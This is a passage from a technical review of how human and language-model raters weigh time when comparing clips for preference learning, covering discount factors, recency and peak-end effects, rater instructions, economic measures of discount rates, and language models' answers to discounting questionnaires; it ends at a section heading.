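Recency, or giving more weight to later moments, is the opposite of discounting. Suppose a robot walks well for the first 25 steps of a 50-step clip, earning a reward of 1 per step, then stumbles for the last 25, earning nothing. In a second clip, it stumbles first and then walks well.

| How the rater scores a clip | Walks, then stumbles | Stumbles, then walks | Higher score |
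|---|---|---|---|
| Sum without discounting | 25 | 25 | tie |
| Discounting, γ = 0.9 | 9.3 | 0.7 | good start |
| Recency, with the same weights reversed | 0.7 | 9.3 | good finish |
| Average of peak and end | 0.5 | 1 | good finish |

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that tests preference-learning algorithms on simulated raters with various flaws. One of these raters gives later steps more weight. It weights step t of an H-step clip by γ^(H−t), where t runs from 1 to H and γ = 0.9. In a 50-step clip, the last step has a weight of 1, the first has a weight of 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.006, and the last ten steps carry about 65 percent of the total weight.

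Lee and colleagues call this rater "myopic" because short-sighted people may remember and focus on the end of a clip. Economists usually use the word for people who give too little weight to the future, which would mean favouring the start of the clip. So a good result with B-Pref's myopic rater is evidence that a method is robust to recency, but not that it is robust to discounting, even though the benchmark describes the rater by a discount factor of 0.9.

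The weights can also be written as

γ^(H−t) = γ^H × (1/γ)ᵗ.

When both clips have the same length, they share the same factor γ^H, so it doesn't affect which one scores higher. This rater therefore ranks clips like someone with an ordinary discount factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. No discount factor between 0 and 1 can represent this ranking. A designer who estimates γ within that range from the rater's answers will probably get a value close to 1, and may conclude that the rater is patient when the rater has forgotten the start of the clip.

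Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. PrefPPO is an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, and PEBBLE reuses past experience so that it needs fewer comparisons. Both fit an undiscounted partial return, whichever rater supplies the answers. Both algorithms did fairly well with raters who always answered correctly but often did poorly with raters who sometimes made random mistakes. In discussing the results, Lee and colleagues don't name the myopic rater as a cause of poor performance.

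Recency may matter little in tasks like these, which give the robot a reward at every step. A robot that walks well at the end of a clip has usually walked well for most of it, so ranking clips by their last ten steps gives mostly the same order as ranking them by all fifty. Recency would change more answers in tasks where early and late events conflict, such as those where the agent has to accept a lower reward now to get a higher one later. A wrong discount factor also does the most harm in those tasks, and B-Pref provides little evidence about them.

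Raters who judge by bootstrapped return can also reasonably favour good endings, because the last frame indicates what will happen next. A robot on its feet has better prospects than one on the floor. To separate this foresight from recency, a designer can compare clips that contain the same events in a different order and end in the same state, so that the prospects after each clip are equal. For example, a van could drive between the same two corners in both clips but pick up a coin early in one and late in the other. Raters who prefer the early coin are discounting, while those who prefer the late one are probably giving extra weight to recent events.

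### Learning the weights

A designer can try to learn the pattern of weights instead of assuming one. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* mentions a 2023 model by Kim and colleagues, the Preference Transformer, which scores a segment by a weighted sum of rewards. Each reward can depend on earlier events in the segment as well as on the current state and action.

If a rater judges by peak and end, the reward for a moment may have to depend on the moments before it. In the earlier discomfort series 2, 5, 8, 4, the peak is 8 and the end is 4, so the score, which is their average, is 6. Without the last rating, the peak and end are both 8, so the score is 8. Adding the final 4 therefore lowers the score by 2. But adding a 4 to a series that consists of a single 2 raises the score from 2 to 4. A reward that depends only on the current moment can't produce both changes,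 with or without a discount factor.

A reward with memory can be defined so that its undiscounted sum always equals the average of peak and end discomfort. The reward at each step is half the increase in the peak so far plus half the change in discomfort since the previous step, with both peak and discomfort starting from zero. For the series 2, 5, 8, 4, the rewards are 2, 3, 3 and −2, which add up to 6, the average of the peak (8) and the end (4).

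A reward that predicts people's answers this well can still be a bad goal. A policy trained to minimise this score would add mild discomfort to the end of a painful episode, because this improves the rating. Kahneman and colleagues call the students' preference for the long trial a mistake. They doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have chosen to keep their hand in the water. If they are right, the designer should include the peak-end pattern when interpreting answers and leave it out of the reward used to train the policy.

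A weighted sum of rewards doesn't by itself separate how good each moment was from how much weight the rater gave it, because doubling a step's weight and halving its reward leaves the score unchanged. If raters respond strongly to the last second of a clip, either a large reward or a large weight could explain it, and the two explanations imply different behaviour for the agent. To tell them apart, the designer needs either a restriction on the weights, such as one fixed pattern for all clips, or comparisons that present the same events in different orders.

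*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) tested the peak-end idea on a different kind of feedback, using 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. They could stop the arm at any time and redirect it. The timing of a correction contains information about what the person thought of the behaviour just before it, but extracting that information requires an assumption.

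Wang compared two assumptions about how a person's opinion of the behaviour changes before they step in. The first is that it falls steadily, and the second, inspired by the peak-end rule, is that it rises to a peak and then drops. Each assumption turns a single correction into many comparisons between neighbouring moments, which are then used to train a model of how good each moment is. The second method also has to estimate when the peak occurred, because nobody can observe it.

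The model with a steady decline worked better. It predicted the time until the next correction with an average error of about 1.2 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for the model with a peak, and it was also better at inferring where the person wanted the object to go. The peak-end rule could still hold, since it describes how people judge an episode afterwards, and these people were reacting to behaviour as it happened. The extra uncertainty about the timing of the peak may also have hurt the model with a peak.

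Wang also tried giving recent moments more weight when forecasting corrections. The forecaster received the model's values for the last ten seconds, and Wang multiplied each value's weight by a factor between 0.7 and 1 for every tenth of a second of its age. A factor of 1, which gives recent moments no extra weight, produced the smallest error in five of the six versions tested. Older moments therefore help predict when people will intervene. This is only weak evidence about how people weigh those moments, because a forecaster can use information that people ignored.

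### Putting a discount factor into words

A designer could choose an inference discount factor and ask raters to use the same value, instead of finding out how they weigh time.

The discount factor γ would mean little to raters, because it applies to one step and they see continuous video. The weight of a reward halves after ln(0.5)/ln(γ) steps. At 10 steps a second, this takes about 7 seconds with γ = 0.99 and about 69 seconds with γ = 0.999. At 20 steps a second, γ = 0.99 halves the weight in about 3.5 seconds, and keeping the half-life at about 7 seconds requires γ = 0.995. Instructions to raters should therefore express the discount in seconds.

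| γ, at 10 steps a second | Time for the weight to halve | Equivalent chance of stopping in any second | Equivalent average time until stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 seconds | 65% | 1 second |
| 0.99 | 7 seconds | 10% | 10 seconds |
| 0.999 | 69 seconds | 1% | 100 seconds |

The instructions could give raters a half-life, telling them that something good counts half as much if it happens seven seconds later. This is short and doesn't depend on the step length. But raters have to work out the weights at other delays themselves, such as about 71 percent after 3.5 seconds and 25 percent after 14. Some may treat seven seconds as a cutoff and ignore whatever comes later. In a two-second clip, the last moment should still get 82 percent of the first moment's weight, so even a rater who follows the instruction perfectly will change their answer only when the clips are nearly equal.

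Researchers could instead ask raters to imagine a 10 percent chance each second that the run stops and nothing afterwards counts. This gives raters a reason to discount and directly applies the hazard interpretation of γ. Because raters know the exact risk, it also removes uncertainty about the hazard rate, one possible cause of hyperbolic discounting.

The drawback is that the answers now depend on raters' attitudes to risk. Suppose the run has a 90 percent chance of surviving each step, and a rater can choose a clip with a reward of 10 now or one with a reward of 12 a step later. The later reward has an expected value of 10.8, so a rater who cares only about expected reward picks it. A rater who dislikes risk might instead value a reward by its square root. The reward now is then worth √10, or 3.16, and the chance of the later one is worth 0.9 × √12, or 3.12, so this rater picks the earlier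 reward. For single rewards like these, this rater understands the instruction but acts as if γ were 0.9², or 0.81.

Raters may also apply the instruction on top of their own impatience. A rater whose own discount factor is 0.95 and who adds a 10 percent chance of stopping ends up with 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. Giving raters a half-life can cause the same problem unless the instruction makes clear that it replaces their own feelings about delay.

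The interface cannot spare raters the arithmetic by showing the discounted sum next to each clip, because calculating that sum requires the reward function, which the designer is trying to learn. Displayed scores could still help teach raters, who would practise with them in a game whose rewards the designer knows and then judge clips from the real task without them.

### Showing, training and asking

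Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested these kinds of intervention, mostly in the delivery game described earlier, in which a van earns and loses money on a grid. All subjects first learned the rewards. In each main experiment, the researchers steered one group towards partial return and another towards regret, and left a control group alone.

In the first experiment, 39 subjects saw each path's score next to the clip, 43 saw its regret, called "opportunity cost", and 42 saw only the paths. The interface included no instruction to use the numbers. Showing them requires the true reward function, so the researchers regard this intervention as a proof of concept.

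The second experiment trained two groups of ten subjects to calculate a score themselves. One group learned the "score so far", which is the partial return, and the other learned the "biggest possible final score", which adds the most that the van could still earn. Both paths in a pair started from the same place, so ranking them by this total also ranks them by regret. The subjects practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on 12, and then judged 50 new pairs without numbers or feedback. The question on screen also named the quantity they had learned, so the results combine the effects of training and wording.

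A follow-up used the same training but then moved the subjects to a new game, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth and the rewards were different. This tests whether the training carries over to a new task, which a designer would need because raters can only train on tasks with known rewards.

The simplest intervention changed only the question, with nine subjects per group. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The partial-return group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the regret group saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

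The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the target model, assuming that a rater who follows that model always picks the path with the better score.

| Intervention | Match with partial return, control → steered | Match with regret, control → steered |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training, same game | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a new game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
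| Changing the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

In every control group, the answers were already closer to regret than to partial return, so training had less room to move answers towards regret, and the partial-return subjects had to go against their inclinations. After training, subjects rated from 1 to 7 how often they agreed with the rule they had learned. The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return, so people can apparently follow a rule they only partly agree with.

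Partial return also carried over to the new game, while regret didn't. The researchers suspect fatigue, because it is hard to work out the best possible continuation in an unfamiliar game. Subjects who had learned the regret rule found it harder to stay focused and felt less able to calculate regret, although they agreed with the rule more. This suggests that raters apply a rule in a new setting only if it is simple enough to calculate there.

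Changing the question had smaller effects and they were hard to predict. In another version of the delivery game, tunnels moved the van to a random place. The researchers asked ten subjects "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make them consider the outcome as well as the decision. Their answers moved significantly towards regret, which ignores luck, but not significantly towards the model the researchers had in mind.

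These groups were small, and the researchers had to replace many subjects. They excluded 33 of the 60 people in the main question experiment and 19 of the 49 in the first training experiment, mostly for failing to show that they understood the game or were paying attention. They also excluded people unevenly, removing 9 of the 19 who learned partial return but only 1 of the 11 who learned regret. The significance tests compare individual answers even though each subject gave about 50, so they probably overstate how certain the results are. The large shifts from showing a number or training in the same game are still convincing, but the ten-point shift from a new question could easily depend on which nine people took part.

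More consistent answers didn't always lead to better behaviour. In most experiments, reward functions learned from steered answers produced near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the control group's. But after training in partial return in the delivery game, the results were comparatively poor, even though the answers fitted the model much better. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of telling from partial return whether an extra step is good or bad. People who naturally consider what comes after the clip supply some of the missing information, and the training teaches them to leave it out.

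### Teaching a given discount factor

The study shows that designers can influence which events raters count, including whether they look beyond the end of the clip. It doesn't show that raters can apply a particular γ, because the tasks had no discounting and most segments lasted only three steps. Even at γ = 0.9, the third step would have kept 81 percent of the weight of the first.

Discounted partial return is probably easier to learn than regret, because the rater doesn't have to find the best continuation. But it is harder than a plain sum, because the rater has to track when each event happened and reduce its weight accordingly. So the successful transfer of partial return to a new game is encouraging but not decisive.

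To test this, researchers would need to teach two groups different half-lives in a game with known rewards, showing the discounted score during practice and hiding it afterwards. They could then offer pairs of clips whose ranking changes at a known discount factor, such as the choice described earlier between 3 now and 3.2 a step later, where the ranking changes at γ = 0.9375. If the lessons worked, the two groups would switch from the earlier to the later reward at different points, each close to the value that group had learned. Repeating the test in a second game would show whether the skill transfers, and repeating it after an hour of rating would show whether it lasts.

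Even if raters learned to apply a given discount factor perfectly, it would be unclear whether their answers expressed their own patience or that of whoever wrote the instructions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people turn their reward function into answers without changing the reward function itself. This separation is harder to maintain for time, because how much someone minds waiting can be part of what they want. Two patients may agree about how bad each day of pain is and still want different treatments, because one would accept a slower recovery with less pain and the other wants to be back at work quickly. If both follow an instruction to use the same half-life, this difference disappears from the data.

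Instructing raters makes the most sense when the discount describes the task, such as a known chance that a delivery robot's battery will fail, because the designer then has better information than the rater. If the designer wants the policy to respect the rater's own impatience, the designer has to measure it, because an instruction would change the impatience the designer is trying to learn.

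## Measuring a rater's discounting with choices about money

Economists and psychologists measure impatience mainly by asking people to choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. A designer could offer raters the same choices before they see any clips and compute an inference discount factor from their answers. This would take a few minutes per rater. But these methods measure how people trade off money over weeks and months, and most clips last seconds.

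### The Kirby questionnaire

Many studies use a list of 27 choices that the psychologist Kris Kirby and colleagues published in 1999. Each choice is between a smaller sum available immediately and a larger sum available later. In the version that college students completed for *Differential relationships between discount rates and health behaviors*, the larger sum was between $25 and $85 and arrived after 7 to 186 days.

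The scoring assumes hyperbolic discounting, so a sum A that arrives in D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today. Each item then has a break-even value of k. One item offers $55 now or $75 in 61 days. For a person who finds these equally good,

55 = 75/(1 + 61k), so k = (75/55 − 1)/61 ≈ 0.006 per day.

People with a higher k take the $55, and people with a lower k wait.

| Choice | Break-even k, per day |
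|---|---|
| $54 now or $55 in 117 days | 0.00016 |
| $80 now or $85 in 157 days | 0.0004 |
| $67 now or $75 in 119 days | 0.001 |
| $69 now or $85 in 91 days | 0.0025 |
| $55 now or $75 in 61 days | 0.006 |
| $41 now or $75 in 20 days | 0.04 |
| $25 now or $60 in 14 days | 0.1 |
| $11 now or $30 in 7 days | 0.25 |

Someone who takes the immediate money in the first four rows and waits in the last four has a k between 0.0025 and 0.006. The scorer records the geometric mean of these bounds, about 0.0039.

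People's answers don't always switch so cleanly. *Delay discounting is associated with the fractional amplitude of low-frequency fluctuations*, a brain-imaging study of adolescents, describes the usual remedy. The scorer finds the k that agrees with most of a person's answers, separately for the nine small, nine medium and nine large rewards, then takes the geometric mean of the three k values. Many researchers also report a consistency score, which *Self-reported history of head injury is associated with cognitive impulsivity* defines as how well the fitted curve predicts the person's answers.

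The questionnaire is cheap partly because people discount real and hypothetical money at similar rates, so researchers don't have to pay out the rewards. But its results agree only loosely with other measures of patience. In *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025), which compared the United States and Japan, k had a correlation of −0.34 with answers to a different question about waiting. The correlation should be negative, because people with a high k should be less willing to wait, but one of this size accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation. Simply counting how often each person chose the later sum gave a stronger correlation, 0.57.

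### Correcting for the diminishing value of money

The formula for k assumes that $75 is 1.36 times as good as $55, because it is 1.36 times as much money. Most people value an extra dollar less when they already have more of them. Economists describe this with a utility function, which converts money into how much it is worth to the person. If utility is money to the power 0.7, $75 is only 1.24 times as good as $55. The same indifference then gives

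k = ((75/55)^0.7 − 1)/61 ≈ 0.004 per day.

A third of the apparent impatience was really a lack of interest in the extra $20.

To make this correction, researchers need to know the curvature of each person's utility function. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008), in *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, gave Danish adults two kinds of task. The first was a price list, a series of choices between a sooner and a later payment, with the interest rate for waiting rising from row to row. Once a person's utility function is known, the row where they switch to the later payment puts bounds on their discount rate.

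The second task uses gambles to find that function. For example, a person might be indifferent between $37 for certain and a 50 percent chance of $100. If they care only about expected utility, then 37^a = 0.5 × 100^a, which gives an exponent a of about 0.7. The researcher uses this exponent when calculating the discount rate from the price list. Andersen and colleagues estimated the exponent and the discount rate jointly and got a rate of about 10 percent a year. An earlier Danish study without the correction got 28 percent, although the two studies also differ in other ways.

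The weakness of this approach is that it takes the utility function from a different kind of decision. Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016) object in *Measuring Discounting without Measuring Utility* that people often violate expected utility when they gamble, which distorts the estimated exponent. They add that even a correct exponent for gambles may not apply to choices that involve delay but no risk.

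### Dividing money between two dates

*Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets* (Andreoni and Sprenger, 2012) measures both patience and curvature from choices about time, without using gambles. Subjects divided 100 tokens between two dates. In one question, a token was worth 16 cents today or 20 cents in 35 days. A subject could take $16 today, $20 in 35 days, or a mixture such as $8 today and $10 later.

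People who value every dollar equally put all their tokens on whichever date is better, while people with curved utility tend to split them. Suppose utility is money to the power a, with a below 1, and the later date has weight w. The best division then satisfies

later payment / sooner payment = [w(1 + r)]^(1/(1 − a)),

where 1 + r is the value of a later token divided by the value of a sooner one, here 20/16 = 1.25. Suppose a subject chooses two equal payments. Then w × 1.25 must equal 1, so w is 0.8, whatever the curvature. Now the researcher reduces a sooner token to 14 cents. With a = 0.7, the subject makes the later payment 1.6 times the sooner one. With a = 0.9, they make it 3.8 times the sooner one. The reaction to a change in the exchange rate therefore reveals a, and the point where the payments are equal reveals w.

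Andreoni and Sprenger asked 97 students at the University of California, San Diego, to make 45 such divisions. The sooner date was 0, 7 or 35 days away, and the later one came 35, 70 or 98 days after that. The average discount rate was between 25 and 35 percent a year, depending on the statistical model. The same students also completed the paired lists of payments and gambles. Their discount rates agreed well across the two methods, but the utility curvature estimated from their token divisions was unrelated to their choices about gambles. This supports the objection to borrowing a utility function from a risk task.

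Some sooner payments came today and others came later, so the researchers could also test for present bias, an extra discount on all delayed rewards. In the standard formula, a reward today has weight 1 and a reward t days away has weight βδᵗ, where δ is an ordinary daily discount factor and β is below 1 for someone with present bias. The students' choices showed no present bias and no hyperbolic discounting.

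### A method without a utility function

Attema and colleagues devised a way to measure discounting without measuring utility. Suppose a person is indifferent between an extra $10 a week during weeks 1 to 30 and the same extra amount during weeks 31 to 65. The first 30 weeks must then have the same total weight as the next 35. This holds however much the person values an extra $10, because both options pay the same weekly amount.

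The measurement works by repeated halving:

1. Find the week that splits the year so that payments in every week before it are as good as payments in every week after it. Each part then holds half of the year's total weight.
2. Split each half in the same way to get quarters.
3. Split the first and last quarters again.

These five questions are enough to draw a person's discount curve for the year. Among the 97 students whose answers Attema and colleagues analysed, the average halfway point was 24.5 weeks instead of 26, so the earlier weeks counted for slightly more. The researchers estimated a discount rate of 35 percent a year, and a traditional method with a separate gambling task gave the same figure. Whether the answers showed impatience declining with delay, as hyperbolic discounting requires, depended on how the researchers rounded them.

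The method gives a crude estimate of any one person's discount rate. A rate of 35 percent a year puts the halfway point at 23.7 weeks, and a rate of 20 percent puts it at 24.7, so an answer that is off by one week changes the estimate by about 15 percentage points. The method also assumes the value of a payment in one week doesn't depend on payments in other weeks. One of two tests rejected this assumption, although 80 of the 97 students gave answers within a week of the prediction.

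Abdellaoui, Kemel and colleagues, in *Time for Tea*, developed another method that avoids assumptions about the shape of utility. They tested it in India on both money and tea consumption. A designer who wants to measure raters therefore has several methods that avoid the curvature problem, but using them answers a narrower question than the one about clips.

### How far the estimates differ

In a 2002 review, the economists Shane Frederick, George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue found published estimates of discount rates ranging from 0 to thousands of percent a year. Andreoni and Sprenger cite the review as evidence that rates above 100 percent are common in experiments, while studies of how much people save and spend imply much lower rates.

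The Kirby item shows how easily small sums produce high rates. Going from $55 to $75 in 61 days is a compounded return of about 540 percent a year. Someone who takes the $55 turns down a return that no bank offers, but may just think the extra $20 isn't worth the trouble of keeping track of a payment for two months.

Part of the spread in estimates comes from which results researchers publish. Matoušek (2018), in *Individual Discount Rates*, collected 434 estimates from 27 studies, found a mean of 40 percent a year, and concluded that selective reporting had roughly doubled the published estimates. A later version, *Individual discount rates* (Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, 2021), gives a corrected mean of 33 percent, so the size of the correction depends on the studies and statistical methods used.

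Much of the remaining variation comes from the design of the experiments. Matousek and colleagues found systematic differences between laboratory and field experiments, and between students and broader samples. Percoco and Nijkamp (2009) reviewed 44 studies in *Estimating individual rates of discount* and found that the design had a decisive effect. They concluded that an average from this literature has "low transfer value", meaning that it is a poor guide to a new setting. Rating clips of a robot is such a setting, and it differs from the pooled studies much more than they differ from each other.

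The evidence also conflicts on how people discount different goods. Matousek and colleagues found that people tend to be less patient about health than about money. *Discounting health and money* (Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2018) found the opposite using the halving method with a representative French sample, with median rates of 6.5 percent a year for money and 2.2 percent for health. The French result is probably the better guide to discounting itself, because the method removes differences in curvature between health and money. In either case, a rate for money is a poor substitute for a rate for something else.

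### Risk, borrowing and the size of the reward

A 2020 review by Jonathan Cohen, Keith Ericson, David Laibson and John Myles White concluded that choices between earlier and later money partly reflect things other than time preference. One is trust in the experimenter. Suppose a person doesn't discount but thinks that any delayed payment has a 10 percent chance of never arriving. They prefer $100 today to $105 next week, because the later payment has an expected value of only $94.50. But they prefer $105 in 53 weeks to $100 in 52 weeks, because the risk is the same for both. Together, these choices look like present bias.

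Andreoni and Sprenger took unusual care to prevent this. They delivered every payment, including those due the same day, to the students' own campus mailboxes. They split a $10 participation fee between the two dates, so each student would receive two cheques whatever they chose. The students addressed their own envelopes, wrote the amounts inside, and received a professor's business card with an invitation to complain if a payment was late. In a survey, 97 percent said they trusted that the money would come. These precautions may explain why the study found no present bias. *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences* (Andreoni and Sprenger, 2012) varied the risk of the payments directly, and its results suggest that people have a preference for certainty that standard models of discounting don't capture.

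Access to credit could also hide a person's impatience. Suppose someone can borrow at 20 percent a year and must choose between $100 now and $150 in a year. Even if they badly want to spend $100 today, they should choose the $150, borrow $100, and pay back $120 next year. A patient person would also choose the $150, so the choices of people who reason this way reflect the interest rate they can borrow at rather than their impatience.

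Most people don't seem to reason this way. Andreoni and Sprenger cite an experiment in which subjects became only slightly more patient after learning about market interest rates and how to exploit them. They also cite research in which people's credit limits were mostly unrelated to their choices. Borrowing is therefore a stronger objection to the theory behind these measurements than to their results.

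People also tend to discount large rewards less than small ones, which is why the Kirby questionnaire uses three sizes of reward. The curved utility used above can't explain this. If utility is money raised to a fixed power, doubling both sums leaves the ratio of their utilities unchanged, so k should stay the same. The effect of size makes it unclear which k a designer should use, because a learned reward isn't in dollars, and nobody can say whether an agent picking up a coin corresponds to a $25 prize or an $85 one.

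People also often discount losses less than gains, and Tannira and Bettencourt show how dread could produce this pattern. Suppose a person discounts at 5 percent a month, but each month of waiting for a loss is as unpleasant as 3 percent of the loss. Over short delays, they will seem to discount the loss at only 2 percent a month. If the unpleasantness exceeds 5 percent of the loss a month, they will prefer to get the loss over with. Matousek and colleagues also found more patience in studies that frame the choice negatively. A clip usually mixes good and bad events, and a preference model with a single γ discounts both at the same rate.

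### Effort and difficulty

Present bias is supposed to explain temptation, as when someone eats dessert now and puts off exercise until tomorrow. People don't consume money when they receive it, so choices about money may be a poor test of present bias. Andreoni and Sprenger make this point about their own study. If people have even modest savings, finding present bias in their choices about money should be surprising.

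In 2015, the economists Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger tested this by asking subjects to divide both money and tedious work between dates. They found little present bias for money but considerably more for work. Across later experiments with divided budgets, estimates of present bias again differ mainly because of the type of reward, although the gap shrinks after correcting for selective reporting. Neither kind of measurement matches rating very closely. Subjects in the experiment did the work themselves, while a rater watches a robot do it.

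Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea argue that hyperbolic discounting of money is partly a mistake. It is difficult to work out what a delayed payment is worth, and people who are unsure may give answers that vary too little with the delay. Suppose a person's considered weights are exponential, with 0.9 for a one-year delay and 0.35 for ten years. Because they are unsure, they answer halfway between these weights and 0.5, giving 0.7 and 0.42. They then appear to discount by 30 percent in the first year but by only about 8 percent a year on average over ten years, which looks hyperbolic.

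Enke, Graeber and Oprea support this explanation with three findings. The hyperbolic pattern was stronger in people whose choices were inconsistent or who said they were unsure. It became stronger when the researchers made the problems more complicated. Nearly the same pattern also appeared in problems that required similar calculations but involved no delay, so impatience can't explain it there.

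It also depends on people understanding that there is no delay. Critics of a companion experiment by Oprea, which applied the same idea to risky choices, replied that many participants had misunderstood the version without risk. If so, they may have answered both versions similarly because they thought the problems were the same. Uncertainty about a hazard could also explain hyperbolic answers, since it can produce the same curve as difficulty without any mistake.

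The dispute affects how a designer should use a hyperbolic estimate. If the pattern is a preference, a trained policy has some reason to respect it. If it comes from confusion, the designer should treat it like the peak-end pattern and use it only to interpret the answers. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2014), in *Discounting Behavior*, argue that telling the many forms of non-constant discounting apart requires several tasks and a range of delays. This would add a lot of work for a rater whose job is to compare clips.

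### From months to seconds

Even a perfect measurement of a rater's choices about money would be almost no help in estimating how they discount rewards within short clips. If a rater discounts exponentially and is indifferent between $55 now and $75 in 61 days, the weight of a reward falls by about 0.5 percent a day, or about 6 parts in 100 million per second, and halves in 136 days. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per step and 10 steps a second, it halves in 7 seconds, about 1.7 million times faster.

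Suppose two clips are identical except that a reward of 10 arrives at the start of one and two seconds later in the other. At the discount rate from the money question, their scores differ by about one millionth, and the logistic preference model predicts that raters will choose the earlier reward 50.00003 percent of the time. Reducing the sampling error to the size of this effect would take about three trillion comparisons.

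The confounds can raise or lower an estimate severalfold, but they don't change this conclusion, because even the highest k on the questionnaire, 0.25 per day, implies that a reward loses only 3 parts per million of its value per second of delay. If raters clearly favour early events in a clip of a few seconds, the cause must be something other than discounting. They may think the agent is likely to fail before the end, or take early success as a sign of skill. If they favour late events, memory is a more likely explanation.

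Present bias is a possible exception, because it lowers the value of any reward that isn't immediate. A rater with β = 0.9 might give 10 percent less weight to everything after the first moment of a clip. The money experiments can't rule this out, since the shortest delay in the Kirby questionnaire is a week. But the rater doesn't receive any of the rewards in the clip, and it isn't clear why the first frame should count as "now" and the second as "later".

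Discounting at this rate remains negligible for much longer tasks. At 0.5 percent a day, a reward at the end of an eight-hour job loses about 0.2 percent of its value, and it takes ten days to lose 5 percent. Rates measured with choices about money could matter when raters judge consequences that unfold over months. For example, a rater might compare two pieces of advice about saving for a house, each with a description of how it works out, or two maintenance schedules for a factory over a year. The table applies several of the estimates to both timescales, treating the annual rates as compound interest.

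| Estimate | Weight lost in 2 seconds | Weight left after 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0.25 per day, the highest questionnaire score | 6 in a million | 2% |
| k = 0.006 per day, from the $55 item | 1 in 10 million | 48% |
| k = 0.004 per day, the same item with curved utility | 1 in 10 million | 58% |
| 33% a year, the corrected mean of Matousek and colleagues | 2 in 100 million | 87% |
| 6.5% a year, the French median for money | 4 in a billion | 97% |
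| 2.2% a year, the French median for health | 1 in a billion | 99% |

The designer can ignore all of these rates over two seconds, but over six months the choice of estimate can determine which plan scores higher. Suppose one plan gives a reward of 10 now and another gives 15 after 180 days. With k = 0.006, the later reward is worth 7.2, so the first plan scores higher. At 33 percent a year, the later reward is worth 13, so the second plan does.

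Because the published estimates differ so much, a designer with a task like this would have to measure discounting in the raters doing the work, preferably with questions about the same kind of outcome. The measurement would still differ from the task, because raters answer the questionnaire about their own money, but when they judge advice for a stranger they may apply the stranger's interests or a general idea of prudence.

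### Asking a language model the same questions

When the rater is a language model, the designer can ask it thousands of questions at little cost. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave the Kirby questionnaire to several models and compared the results with Kirby's original human data.

| Respondent | k, per day | Consistency |
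|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 93% |
| A Gemini model | 0.0016 | 93% |
| A Claude model | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Human controls | 0.013 | 96% |
| Human heroin patients | 0.025 | 94% |

By this measure, the models were five to eight times more patient than the human controls. Three models scored 0.0016, but they may still discount at different rates, because the questionnaire only places a respondent between neighbouring items. Their score is the geometric midpoint between the items that break even at 0.001 and 0.0025.

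A second test casts doubt on whether the score measures a stable preference. For each item, Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the point where the model switched its answer. Qwen3-4B switched on 26 of the 27 items, and the median k from these points was 0.018. So the same model appears much more patient than people on the standard questionnaire but slightly less patient than people in this test.

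Asking the models to reason in writing first didn't fix this. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 10 of the 27 items, and it once chose $31 today over $620 in a week, citing immediate needs. Qwen3-8B, when told to act as a heroin patient, chose $54 in 117 days over $54 at once, which no discount factor between 0 and 1 can produce. Its stated reason was that waiting might help with impulse control.

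Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found similar irregularities in *Sparks of Rationality*. They varied the delay and the extra money offered for waiting, then fitted a logistic model to the language models' choices. Even with reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B needed less extra money to accept a longer delay, which is the reverse of discounting. Qwen3-8B needed more, as a person would, but discounted only weakly over short delays.

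The order of the options can affect a model's choice more than their timing does. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, sometimes with a deadline for when the money had to be useful. With a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 would arrive in time. A newer version of the small Qwen model chose the ten-year option about half the time, mainly because it picked whichever option came first. When the researchers swapped the order, it gave the same answer in at most 6 percent of cases. Several larger models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose the $20,000 at least 95 percent of the time. Not all language models fail this way, but a designer should present each pair in both orders before interpreting a model's answers as patience.

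Developers can also directly change how steeply a model discounts delayed money. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, asked Qwen3-32B to advise a user choosing between one sum now and another after a delay of an hour to ten years. On average, the later sum had to be 2.7 times the immediate one before the model recommended waiting. The researchers derived a vector from pairs of short-term and long-term answers to other questions and added it to the model's activations. Depending on the vector's direction, this lowered the ratio to 1.1 or raised it to 8.3. Those results came from the strongest interventions, which were large compared with the activations themselves, so ordinary use is unlikely to shift the model as much.

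It is also unclear whose impatience such answers describe. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes an exchange in which a user asked a model how it had answered a series of choices about small sums. The model replied that it had no preferences of its own, and that it had recognised a classic experiment, recalled that people discount hyperbolically, and estimated where a typical person would switch. A model's explanation isn't reliable evidence of how it produced an answer. But the Kirby items have been in print since 1999, and a model trained on the literature could reproduce human results without discounting in the same way when it compares two segments.

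## Estimating the discount factor from the comparisons themselves

A designer could fit γ to the raters' comparisons along with the reward function, instead of asking raters about money. This is a small change to the code, but the fitting procedure will return a value of γ even when the comparisons contain no information about it. So the designer first needs to know whether γ is identifiable, that is, whether unlimited comparisons of the same kind would determine it.

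### When the answers depend on γ

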